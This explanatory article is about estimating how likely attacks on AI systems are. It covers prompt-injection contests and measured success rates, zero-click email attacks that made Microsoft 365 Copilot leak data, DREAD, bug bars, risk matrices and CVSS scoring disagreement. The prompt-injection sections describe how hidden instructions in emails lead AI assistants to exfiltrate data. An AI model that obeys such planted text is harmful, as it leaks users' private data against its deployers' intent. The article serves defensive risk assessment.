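# Estimating how likely attacks on and with AI systems are: expert disagreement, pooled judgement and threats with little or no record

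## What a likelihood estimate in a threat model is

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how, ideally before anyone builds or changes the system. The written result is a threat model. Security engineers have done threat modelling for ordinary software since about the end of the 1990s, and they now do it for AI systems too. Most methods also involve estimating how likely each threat is, because the budget is usually too small to fix everything that could go wrong.

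A widely used outline comes from Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. None of them requires a probability, but a team that finds forty threats and has time to fix ten must rank them before deciding what to do. The options Shostack lists (mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it) also all presuppose some view of the risk's size. A team can't sensibly accept a risk, for example, without judging it small enough. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter on securing AI systems, explicitly tells readers to rank threats by severity and probability. It adds that a small start-up building on someone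 else's model will get a very different ranking from a multinational that sells AI products.

"Threat model" has two uses. In security work it describes attacks on a given system, such as one company's email assistant. In AI risk research it also means an account of how an AI capability could lead to harm, such as how a model that writes good code might help a ransomware gang hit more hospitals. In that example the AI is the attacker's tool, and the targets are the hospitals' computers. Gangs already attack hospitals without AI, so in this second use the quantity to estimate is usually how much AI adds to their success, their reach or their number of attempts, which researchers call uplift.

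### How likely is prompt injection?

A threat model for an AI assistant that summarises an employee's email and can send messages might include an estimate of how likely prompt injection is. Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a language model makes it act against the intentions of those who deployed it. Here the text would arrive in an ordinary-looking email, and the employee would only have to ask for a summary for the attack to work.

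Someone will almost certainly send such an email to an AI assistant in the next year, because people already do. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

Suppose instead that a skilled attacker picks this one assistant, knows roughly what defends it and can send as many emails as it takes. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest to attack a simulated assistant of this kind. In one setting, the attacker had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, 60% of the teams that tried got past a text classifier trained to spot injections, and 17% got past all the defences combined. The estimated chance that such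 an attacker succeeds therefore ranges from about one in six to better than even, depending on the defences.

The chance that any single malicious email works is much lower. Fewer than 1% of the 371,000 submissions in the contest's first phase succeeded end to end. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability to one-shot attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

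The next question is whether a criminal will get this company's data out through this assistant within twelve months. Such thefts look rare on the public record. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways an attacker could make Microsoft's workplace assistant leak private data just by sending an email. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November 2026, and the researchers who found them knew of no real attacks. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) nevertheless mentions a "campaign" to steal data from victims, so a tally based on headlines would have included an attack that no one was known to have carried out. But the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful attacks can go unnoticed. Most of the scenarios in the contest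 that Dziemian and colleagues ran required the attack to leave no trace in the answer shown to the user, and thousands of attempts still succeeded.

What counts as success matters as much as who attacks and for how long. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 24,000 emails, between 6% and 7% of the total, led the assistant to send the right message to the right address. Only about 3,000 of those also escaped the detectors, so the success rate is roughly eight times as high if detected emails count. Web measurements similarly depend on who counts as an attacker. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed some 15,000 injections in web pages and server responses. In their broadest sample, site operators had planted about four fifths of the injections themselves, some to keep AI scrapers away from their content.

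"How likely is prompt injection?" has no answer, then, until someone fixes the system, the attacker, the period and what counts as success.

### Likelihood, severity and risk

Likelihood is the chance that a stated threat occurs in a stated period. People give it as a probability (2% this year), a frequency (three times a year) or a rating (low). Severity is how bad a flaw or attack would be if someone used it, regardless of how likely that is. Risk is usually calculated as likelihood times impact, where impact is the loss. For example, if a leak has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, which a company can compare with the price of a better filter.

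Ratings do not multiply in this way, because low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no meaningful distances between the values. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, a threat with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4 and ranks above one with low likelihood and high impact, which scores 3. If they are numbered 1, 3 and 10, which keeps the same order, the scores become 9 and 10, and the ranking reverses even though nothing new is known about either threat.

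The natural starting point for a likelihood estimate is a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened. For an email assistant, that would be the number of known break-ins per assistant per year, but the base rate helps little when that count is at or near zero. Analysts then often turn to expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts and recording how unsure they are. A Delphi study is an elicitation in rounds, in which the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Pooling combines several people's estimates into one number or distribution, most simply by taking the mean or the median, although the choice of formula can change the result. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the threats that a well-calibrated forecaster puts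 at 10% should occur. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are few of these for rare attacks.

### Attackers respond to estimates

Attack likelihoods lack the stability of disk failure rates, because attackers choose their targets, react to defences and learn from each other. A disk manufacturer can run ten thousand disks for a year, count the failures and expect a similar rate in the next batch, and the forecast has no effect on the disks.

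*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. NIST staff tested agents running on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in the public test suite worked 11% of the time. Red teamers (people paid to test a system by attacking it) then wrote attacks for that model, and the best of these attacks worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but an estimate based on the 11% figure would have been badly wrong even though the model had not changed.

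Attackers also adapt to defences. The organisers strengthened the defences between the two phases of LLMail-Inject, and afterwards they ran the same detectors over the attacks from both phases. The original text classifier caught 60% of the attacks from the first phase but only 43% from the second. Attacks that work against one target also often work against others. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, on the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, notes that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to beat the weaker ones. One attacker's success can therefore raise the likelihood for organisations that the attacker never looked at.

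An estimate can change the likelihood of the attack it describes. Suppose a company rates prompt injection by email as likely, buys a good filter and suffers no incident. The forecast looks wrong, though it may have been right about the assistant without the filter. If the company also rates injection through calendar invitations as unlikely and leaves that route open, attackers who find email blocked have a reason to try the calendar. A usable estimate has to state which defences it assumes. Even then, its accuracy is hard to check, because the people who acted on it changed the outcome.

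### Why two people give different numbers

Two analysts who disagree about the email assistant may be answering different questions. One gives a 95% chance that a malicious email will arrive, while the other gives a 1% chance that data will leak. They may no longer disagree once they agree on the wording of the question.

They may also hold different evidence. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, point out that defenders increasingly have little or no view of how others trained or run the AI components they buy, and have no settled process for quantifying the risks they inherit. The vendor's staff can see more. Vendors also differ in the evidence they hold. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attack data for its own models, and gave the full set to two government institutes. Sharing evidence narrows this kind of gap, which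 is partly why Delphi studies run in rounds.

Analysts may also have read the same reports and weighed them differently. One reader of the three Copilot flaws sees that researchers found the holes before criminals did and the vendor closed them, and lowers the estimate. Another sees three holes in one heavily defended product within a few months, assumes that more remain, and raises it. Both readings are reasonable, and the facts published so far do not show which is right. Only this last sort of disagreement is strictly about likelihood. A wide spread of survey answers does not by itself show which sort produced it, and pooling averages the answers whatever the cause.

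### What makes AI systems harder to score

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, notes that traditional threat modelling developed around software with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing. A language model can give different outputs for the same input. It also tends to follow instructions wherever they appear, and it may have tools and memory that spread an error to other systems. Microsoft therefore asks teams to reason about ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe failures.

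Because an AI system's outputs vary, a likelihood estimate needs to specify the number of tries. When NIST repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that one attack on a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, with no safeguards in place. The attack never worked in a restricted coding environment. The 200-try rate can't be calculated from the single-try rate by treating each try as an independent 17.8% chance, because success within 200 tries would then be almost certain. Some versions of the task must therefore resist the attack far better than others, and the average doesn't show which ones.

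Models also change often. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the same stored attacks on models that were not in their contest, and 58% worked on GPT-4o and 23% on the later GPT-5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over its predecessor in agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection. An estimate for an email assistant can therefore become outdated as soon as the vendor changes the underlying model, so someone has to keep track of these changes.

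The record of attacks on AI systems is short and keeps changing. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories to a list that was about a year old, after test attacks on deployed systems had confirmed some of the original predictions and disproved others. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) covers 30,552 distinct injections aimed at AI agents that browse the web. The number of different combinations of attack type, placement and goal it counted rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026, with new ones in every quarter. A base rate calculated from 2025 data would not have covered any of the additions.

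Microsoft's guidance concludes that multiplying impact by likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". Its example is a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions and so, in a product used worldwide, perhaps thousands of times a day. Taken alone, the example shows a mistake about units, because one in a million is a likelihood per interaction and a ranking needs the likelihood per day across the whole deployment. After that conversion, impact times likelihood is large, as it should be. The conversion doesn't address Microsoft's other worry, that people who see "unlikely" beside a severe threat tend to stop looking at it. Microsoft proposes setting priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. That guards against false comfort, but a team with twelve severe threats and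 money to deal with four can't choose among them by impact alone. Some practitioners would give up scoring likelihood altogether, a position with roots in DREAD, a rating scheme that Microsoft once used and then dropped.

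## Microsoft's DREAD ratings and why they were dropped

Microsoft engineers devised DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats, in the early 2000s during a drive to find security holes in Visual Studio, the company's programming tools. The University of Wisconsin course chapter *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team with starting it. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, also of Microsoft, published it in the second edition of their *Writing Secure Code* around the end of 2002.

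Microsoft gave up DREAD within a few years, though not in every group at once. In August 2007 LeBlanc wrote on a Microsoft blog that the Office group still used the original scoring and that some operational groups had changed the weights. A year later, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) described the company's method at the time as four steps, none of which involved DREAD: draw a diagram of the software, list the threats, mitigate them and check the work. Various companies and government organisations elsewhere still use DREAD, according to the University of Wisconsin chapter.

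### Five ratings and one average

The name comes from the initials of the five ratings. Whoever reported a flaw scored each one from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and averaged the scores. Here are invented scores from two competent raters for a prompt injection against the email assistant.

| Rating | What it measures | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | How bad a successful attack would be | 8 | 8 |
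| Reproducibility | How reliably the attack works | 10 | 4 |
| Exploitability | How little skill, access and effort it takes | 7 | 4 |
| Affected users | How many users it would hit | 6 | 6 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker would find the flaw | 9 | 5 |
| Average | | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Neither rater has made a mistake. The first gives reproducibility a 10 because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works, and the second gives it a 4 because any single email usually fails. The first also assumes an attacker who has read about similar attacks on other assistants, while the second assumes an outsider who doesn't know what this assistant can do or what protects it.

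The two raters agree about damage and affected users, so the whole gap between their scores comes from the other three ratings, which stand in for likelihood. The first rater's total for those three is 26 and the second's is 13. If the team fixes everything that scores above 6.5, the sample cut-off in Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates*, it fixes this flaw if the first rater reports it but not if the second does.

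Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives a more extreme pair of scores, also invented. A developer and a tester rate the same flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to the database through a web page for administrators. The developer's average is 3.8 and the tester's is 10.0. They differ partly on likelihood, because the developer thinks the attack needs an expert, while the tester knows that free tools automate it. But they also rate damage at 5 and 10 while giving the same reason, word for word. The developer rates affected users at 1 because there are few administrators, and the tester rates it at 10 because the people affected are administrators. Damage and affected users account for 14 of the 31 points between the two totals, so the scores would still be far apart without the likelihood ratings.

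LeBlanc thought the five ratings were reasonable and blamed the average. A well-known nuisance with a damage rating of 1 and 10 for everything else averages 8.2. So does a flaw that would destroy everything but is hard to find, with 1 for discoverability and 10 for the rest. LeBlanc also couldn't say what separated a discoverability of 6 from a 7, and in the Microsoft post proposed three levels instead, numbered 1 to 3. Under this variant damage, reproducibility and affected users set a severity from 1 to 5, with damage counting most. Exploitability and discoverability can then raise the priority by up to four steps. (LeBlanc counted reproducibility as severity, although how often an attack works is surely part of the chance that it succeeds.)

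The variant does little to resolve the disagreement between the two raters of the email assistant. If 1 to 3 counts as low, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, their results are 8 and 5 out of a possible 9. A 5 means a fix in the next service pack, and a 9 means a high-priority security bulletin. The coarser scale ends arguments over whether a rating should be 6 or 7, but these raters disagreed about what the attacker knows and how often the attacker can try.

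### Discoverability

LeBlanc called discoverability perhaps the most controversial of the five ratings. It belongs in an estimate of likelihood because nobody can use a flaw that nobody has found, but it can change quickly. Shostack's example in Shostack + Friends Blog is a flaw whose discoverability rises from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday because someone has posted the details to a public mailing list. That change alone adds 1.8 to the average, enough to move a flaw from 5.5, where it could wait, to an urgent 7.3.

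Microsoft also had separate rules for flaws that outsiders reported. These rules repeatedly conflicted with DREAD, which Shostack gives as the reason Microsoft dropped it. Developers also tend to underestimate how easily others will find flaws in their product.

LeBlanc advised taking no comfort from a low discoverability rating but being alarmed by a high one. That seems right, but it is incompatible with averaging the ratings, because a low rating always pulls the average down. A team could give every flaw a 10 for discoverability, on the assumption that somebody will eventually find it. The rating would then have no effect on how the flaws are ranked, as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* for any factor that is the same for every risk.

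### Written rules instead of scores

Shostack's main complaint is that DREAD came without calibration, meaning agreed examples of what a 6 or a 7 looks like. Different raters therefore give inconsistent scores, especially in the middle of the scale, where a cut-off such as 6.5 falls. In a 2008 paper, Shostack also writes that numbers without defined scales can make a judgement look like a calculation.

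Later users have tried to supply the definitions. In the University of Wisconsin version, exploitability is 10 if the attacker needs only a web browser and 2.5 if the attacker needs advanced programming and networking skills. That would help the two raters a little. The damage scale is less convincing because it gives 5 for information disclosure and 8 for a compromise of non-sensitive user data, and a leaked email could count as either.

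Microsoft replaced DREAD with the bug bar, a table of rules that assigns a severity to a flaw according to its effects. Sullivan explains that the person reporting a flaw first picks its effect from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reporter then records whether the flaw is in a server or in software on a user's machine, along with facts such as whether the attacker has to log in. The table gives the severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In the version that Sullivan built for Microsoft's bug-tracking software, a team could raise the severity but not lower it.

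The ratings in Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* depend heavily on definitions. A flaw that lets an attacker crash a server until an administrator restarts it is Important if the attacker can stay anonymous, and Moderate if the attacker must log in. If an anonymous attacker can only overload the server with a flood of traffic, and the server recovers soon after the flood stops, the flaw is Moderate in a default or common feature and Low in any other. The document defines a default or common feature as one that is active out of the box or reaches more than 10% of users.

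Microsoft (2023) extended the bug bar to AI systems. It rates a prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data as Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the user has to click at least once. The raters of the email assistant could still disagree about whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction, but that is one question instead of five, and adding one line to the rules would settle it.

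The bug bar still partly reflects likelihood. An attack that needs a click will succeed less often than one that doesn't, and according to the AI table, assessors also consider ease of exploitation. But the rules now settle most of this in advance. Microsoft publishes a separate Exploitability Index to help customers judge how likely someone is to exploit a given flaw.

The bug bar does not rank flaws that share a rating, so a team with thirty Important flaws cannot use it to decide which to fix first. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, part of its threat modelling training, nevertheless tells teams to rank threats by their organisation's bug bar.

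### Cox on risk matrices

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, where each cell has a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when both are in the correct cells.

A grid might rate a threat's likelihood and loss as either low or high. Likelihood is high at 50% a year or more, and loss is high at $500,000 or more. The threat's priority is high if both ratings are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

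| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Priority in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| B | 5% | $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks B first, though its expected loss is a quarter of A's.

The problem gets worse if the more harmful threats are also the rarer ones, which is common. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) set out the relationship that Cox used, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. A and B both fit this relationship if the constant is 0.75 and losses are in millions of dollars. Every low-priority threat that fits it then has an expected loss above $125,000, and every medium-priority one has an expected loss of $125,000 or less. Choosing at random between a low and a medium threat of this kind would therefore be better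 than relying on their ratings.

Using more levels reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that combinations of likelihood and loss with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so some cells always contain a mixture of larger and smaller risks. Cox also derived the only three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid that meets some modest consistency rules. That scheme rates everything in the lowest likelihood row as low priority, even at the highest level of loss, which is a problem when assessing rare but severe attacks on AI systems.

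It is less clear how much harm risk matrices do in practice. Krisper repeats a case from Cox, based on a US military standard, in which five one-ounce fuel leaks an hour arguably rank below one ten-pound leak a week, though they add up to 52.5 pounds. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, whose severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation. The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, but the low category included risks a thousandfold apart. They found a reversed ranking only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. They could run this test because health agencies had estimated how common each infection was. Security teams seldom have similar estimates for attacks on AI.

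### The case for leaving likelihood out

One response to these problems is to stop scoring likelihood and work through the threats. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack wrote that a brief look at almost any application reveals plenty of "boring" issues that need fixing, such as poor checks on input. Estimating likelihood would be wasted effort for many of these. If nobody needs the email assistant to write to addresses outside the company, an engineer can switch that off faster than two raters could agree on a score. DREAD also left out the cost of the fix, which Shostack regards as half of what a team has to measure.

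Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* applies the argument to AI. At a National Academies meeting on securing AI systems, Shostack heard repeated calls to focus on high-priority threats and found them worrying. People may prioritize whatever comes to mind first. They may stop looking once they have a few threats that seem serious, or enough to use up the budget. A team that settles early on prompt injection by email, for example, may never consider injection through calendar invitations. People may also misjudge likelihood or impact without writing either down, so nobody goes back to the threats they ignored.

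It also matters whose priorities count. Shostack observes that much academic work on language model security concerned model theft, which matters to the companies that build models but is perhaps less important than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting.

The post gives no data on how often teams stop too early, so this is a practitioner's warning rather than a finding. Shostack still accepts ranking, but he wants teams to finish asking what can go wrong first and to rank later, when they decide what to do. Likelihood matters again at that step, as it does whenever a team decides to accept a risk.

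### The reply from those who favour numbers

After a team has made the cheap fixes, it has to choose which of the others to fund. An anonymous reader in the Schneier on Security discussion argued for looking at the riskiest places first, and Shostack agreed.

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, who argue for quantifying security risk in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), go further. In their view, a team that refuses to state a likelihood still uses one. Suppose the team facing threats A and B can afford to remove only one, both fixes cost the same, and it picks B because B's loss would be twice as large. That choice lowers the expected loss more than removing A would only if B is more than half as likely as A. The team has therefore assumed a ratio of likelihoods that nobody wrote down and nobody can challenge. If B's likelihood is 5% and A's is 40%, removing A would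 lower the expected loss four times as much.

Krisper, who builds on Hubbard's work, describes replacing the ratings with ranges. Analysts give a plausible range for each input, a computer draws many combinations of values from those ranges, and the organisation compares the resulting spread of losses with the losses it is willing to accept. Someone who thinks the chance of a leak is between 1% and 40% can record exactly that, whereas a rating of "medium" would hide the uncertainty.

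The usual objection to building a quantitative model is that there is too little data. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, answers that experts should then help to build the model instead of filling in a matrix, and uses earthquake damage as an example. Earthquakes are a favourable case because geologists have records of how often they happen and how strong they are, and because earthquakes, unlike attackers, don't change targets in response to defences. For an AI attack with no record, the experts' ranges may be so wide that the team can't use the model to decide which threat to deal with first, though it would at least know how little evidence it had for its ranking.

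Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), which summarises Hubbard's criticisms, notes that even simple scoring models can beat intuition, provided that someone checks their predictions against what happens. Neither Sullivan nor Shostack reports such a check for DREAD, and neither measured how much raters disagreed when they used it. Researchers have measured rater disagreement for CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

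## Scores for software flaws: rater agreement and exploit prediction

CVSS scores mostly describe flaws in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an ID number. CVE-2025-32711, usually called EchoLeak, is a real case of the attack on the email assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data once the user asked it a question. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June 2025 and rated it 9.3 out of 10. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, rated it 7.5.

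### How the base score works

Both numbers are base scores, which is what people usually mean by "the CVSS score". FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, asks scorers to choose a value for each of eight metrics. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the values that Microsoft and NIST chose under version 3.1.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network | Network |
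| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much data leaks | High | High |
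| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | None | None |
| Base score | | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Each metric value has a fixed constant. The exploitability is 8.22 times the constants for the first four metrics, or 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, which is about 3.89. NIST and Microsoft agree on this part. For the impact, NIST records only a high loss of confidentiality, which has a constant of 0.56, and 6.42 × 0.56 is about 3.60. Exploitability and impact add up to 7.48, which the formula rounds up to 7.5.

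Microsoft rated the integrity loss as low, which has a constant of 0.22. The formula combines the two losses as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22), or about 0.66. A changed scope has its own impact formula, which gives 4.72. It also multiplies the final sum by 1.08, which gives 9.29, rounded up to 9.3. Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores, and integrity for 0.7.

Both views of the scope are defensible. Copilot is the flawed component, and the emails and files it leaks belong to other services with their own access controls. But Copilot can read only what its user can read, so arguably no boundary was crossed until the data left the company.

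The constants in the CVSS formula come from expert opinion about severity. The group that maintains CVSS sorted some real flaws into severity levels and adjusted the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested the result with 12 members of that group, who judged 66 combinations of metric values covering 90% of the flaws in NIST's database. The official scores were on average 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgements. The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, but the test used no data on attacks.

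### Why the score is not a likelihood

FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's weaknesses and default defences, so the base score leaves out what DREAD called discoverability. It also doesn't reflect whether anyone wants to attack the product.

Some of the metrics bear on likelihood. For example, FIRST gives network attacks a higher score because more people are in a position to carry them out. But the formula adds exploitability to impact, whereas a risk calculation would multiply likelihood by loss. A flaw that does the maximum damage therefore still scores 6.0 even if only an administrator standing at the machine could use it, under rare conditions and with someone else's help.

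Optional "temporal" metrics adjust the score for facts that change, such as whether exploit code exists. Microsoft recorded EchoLeak as having an official fix and no proven exploit code, which lowers its score only from 9.3 to 8.1. Even the most favourable temporal values cut a score by only about a fifth.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". According to the same page, when a vendor publishes a flaw without details, NIST assumes the worst and scores it 10.0. This is a cautious way to rate severity, but a reader who takes the score for a likelihood would treat the missing details as evidence that an attack is likely.

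Many organisations use the scores as a measure of risk anyway. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 56% used CVSS in risk assessment and 59% used it to decide which flaws to fix first. Only 55% used any of the optional scores at work. The SANS Internet Storm Center argues that a flaw scored 9.8 but dormant in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

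### Do scorers agree?

Wunder and colleagues mainly studied whether different people give the same flaw the same score. They focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope after asking experienced users which metrics caused arguments. Each of the 196 participants scored four real flaws from written descriptions.

Scope had the worst results overall. About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed" for each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared it, although the official guidance gives "changed" as the right answer for two of them and "unchanged" for the other three. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and the answers did carry almost no information about the flaw.

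Participants agreed even less on user interaction for stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs for everyone who visits. Of the participants, 58% answered that the attack needs user interaction, and most of the rest answered that it does not. FIRST's examples count the visit itself as interaction. By that reasoning, asking Copilot a question might count too, so a third scorer could reasonably dispute the "none" that both Microsoft and NIST chose for EchoLeak. With "required", Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NIST's 6.5, each one severity level lower.

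These results probably overstate how much published scores vary. The researchers picked metrics that they expected to cause trouble, and participants worked alone, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But Wunder and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from NIST's. That survey used an older version of CVSS, and most of its flaws were chosen at random.

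Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people matched the official guidance. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. Some participants chose values to produce the score they wanted. One admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get a low score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, mixed with two that were new to them. About 40 of them (68%) changed their severity rating for at least one of the repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. If people had learned something about these flaws in the meantime, most of the changes would probably have gone in one direction. The near balance looks more like noise, which suggests that some of the disagreement between scorers comes from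 each person's own inconsistency rather than from differences between them.

Since the survey, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* has dropped scope, separated damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems, and split user interaction into passive and active. These changes should help with the two worst problems in the survey, although the EchoLeak scores still use version 3.1.

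Disagreements between raters may also become harder to see. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the submitter had already given one, because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Under that policy, EchoLeak would probably have had only Microsoft's score of 9.3. Some readers already miss the second score. For example, vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) attributes the 9.3 to NIST's database and calls it the only rating.

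### When pooled rankings agree

Averaging several experts' answers is an obvious way to reduce noise. Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, tested this with 39 security professionals from seven groups, including penetration testers, software architects and vulnerability researchers. A senior member of CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security, designed a realistic but fictional government system. Six CESG experts listed ten ways to attack it, such as emailing a malicious PDF. After a briefing, the 39 professionals each ranked the attacks, alone and under exam conditions, by how difficult they would be to carry out undetected.

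The experts ranked the ten attacks very differently. One attack, which most of them thought fairly easy, received every rank from 1 to 10. Nine of the ten appeared in at least eight different positions, so the ranking a client received would have depended heavily on which expert they hired.

Agreement within the groups also varied a lot. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.33 to 0.88 across the groups. The lowest figure came from a group of five, where random rankings would average 0.2. But when the researchers averaged the rankings within each group, the seven averages were very similar. These averages combined individual rankings that the groups had not discussed, so their similarity doesn't reflect agreement reached through debate.

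Averaged rankings should agree more closely than individual ones. If each expert's ranking combines a shared view with independent personal quirks, averaging four experts' rankings halves the typical size of the quirks and leaves the shared view unchanged. Miller and colleagues also compared each group with the average of all 39 experts, which raises the agreement a little because that average includes the group's own members.

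The professionals did share a view, though. In an earlier trial with six experts, W was 0.82, against 0.12 for six random rankings put through the same procedure. These professionals may have ranked the attacks alike because they had sound knowledge of how such systems fail, or because they had the same training, the same briefing or the same out-of-date belief about what antivirus software catches. Averaging would preserve the effect of any of these equally well. Nobody attacked the fictional system, so the rankings could not be checked against a right answer.

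Miller and colleagues think consensus is more likely to be right when expertise and agreement are both high, though they accept that it is not "ground truth". Their argument is plausible for familiar attacks on familiar systems, but weaker for a new attack on an AI system, where experts have had little feedback and many have read the same few reports. Five of the 39 rankings had little or no correlation with the overall average, and the researchers warn against dismissing the people who gave them, because some may know about something new.

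The experts also ranked difficulty, which is only one factor in likelihood. An attacker may choose a harder route because it leads to more that they can steal.

### Predicting exploitation from data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. Unlike the experts in the CESG exercise, its developers can compare their estimates with what happens. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, points out in its guide *Assessing Vulnerability Risks* that the score covers attempts against any system anywhere. It is not the chance that a particular company will be attacked, and failed attempts count too.

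The model's inputs are facts about each flaw, such as the vendor, the type of weakness, the time since publication and whether exploit code is public. According to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025), the first version had only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning and far more variables. The model learns from records of exploitation, and its developers have evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws each month. Some of this evidence comes from companies such as F5 Labs, whose sensors detect internet-wide scanning and attempted attacks.

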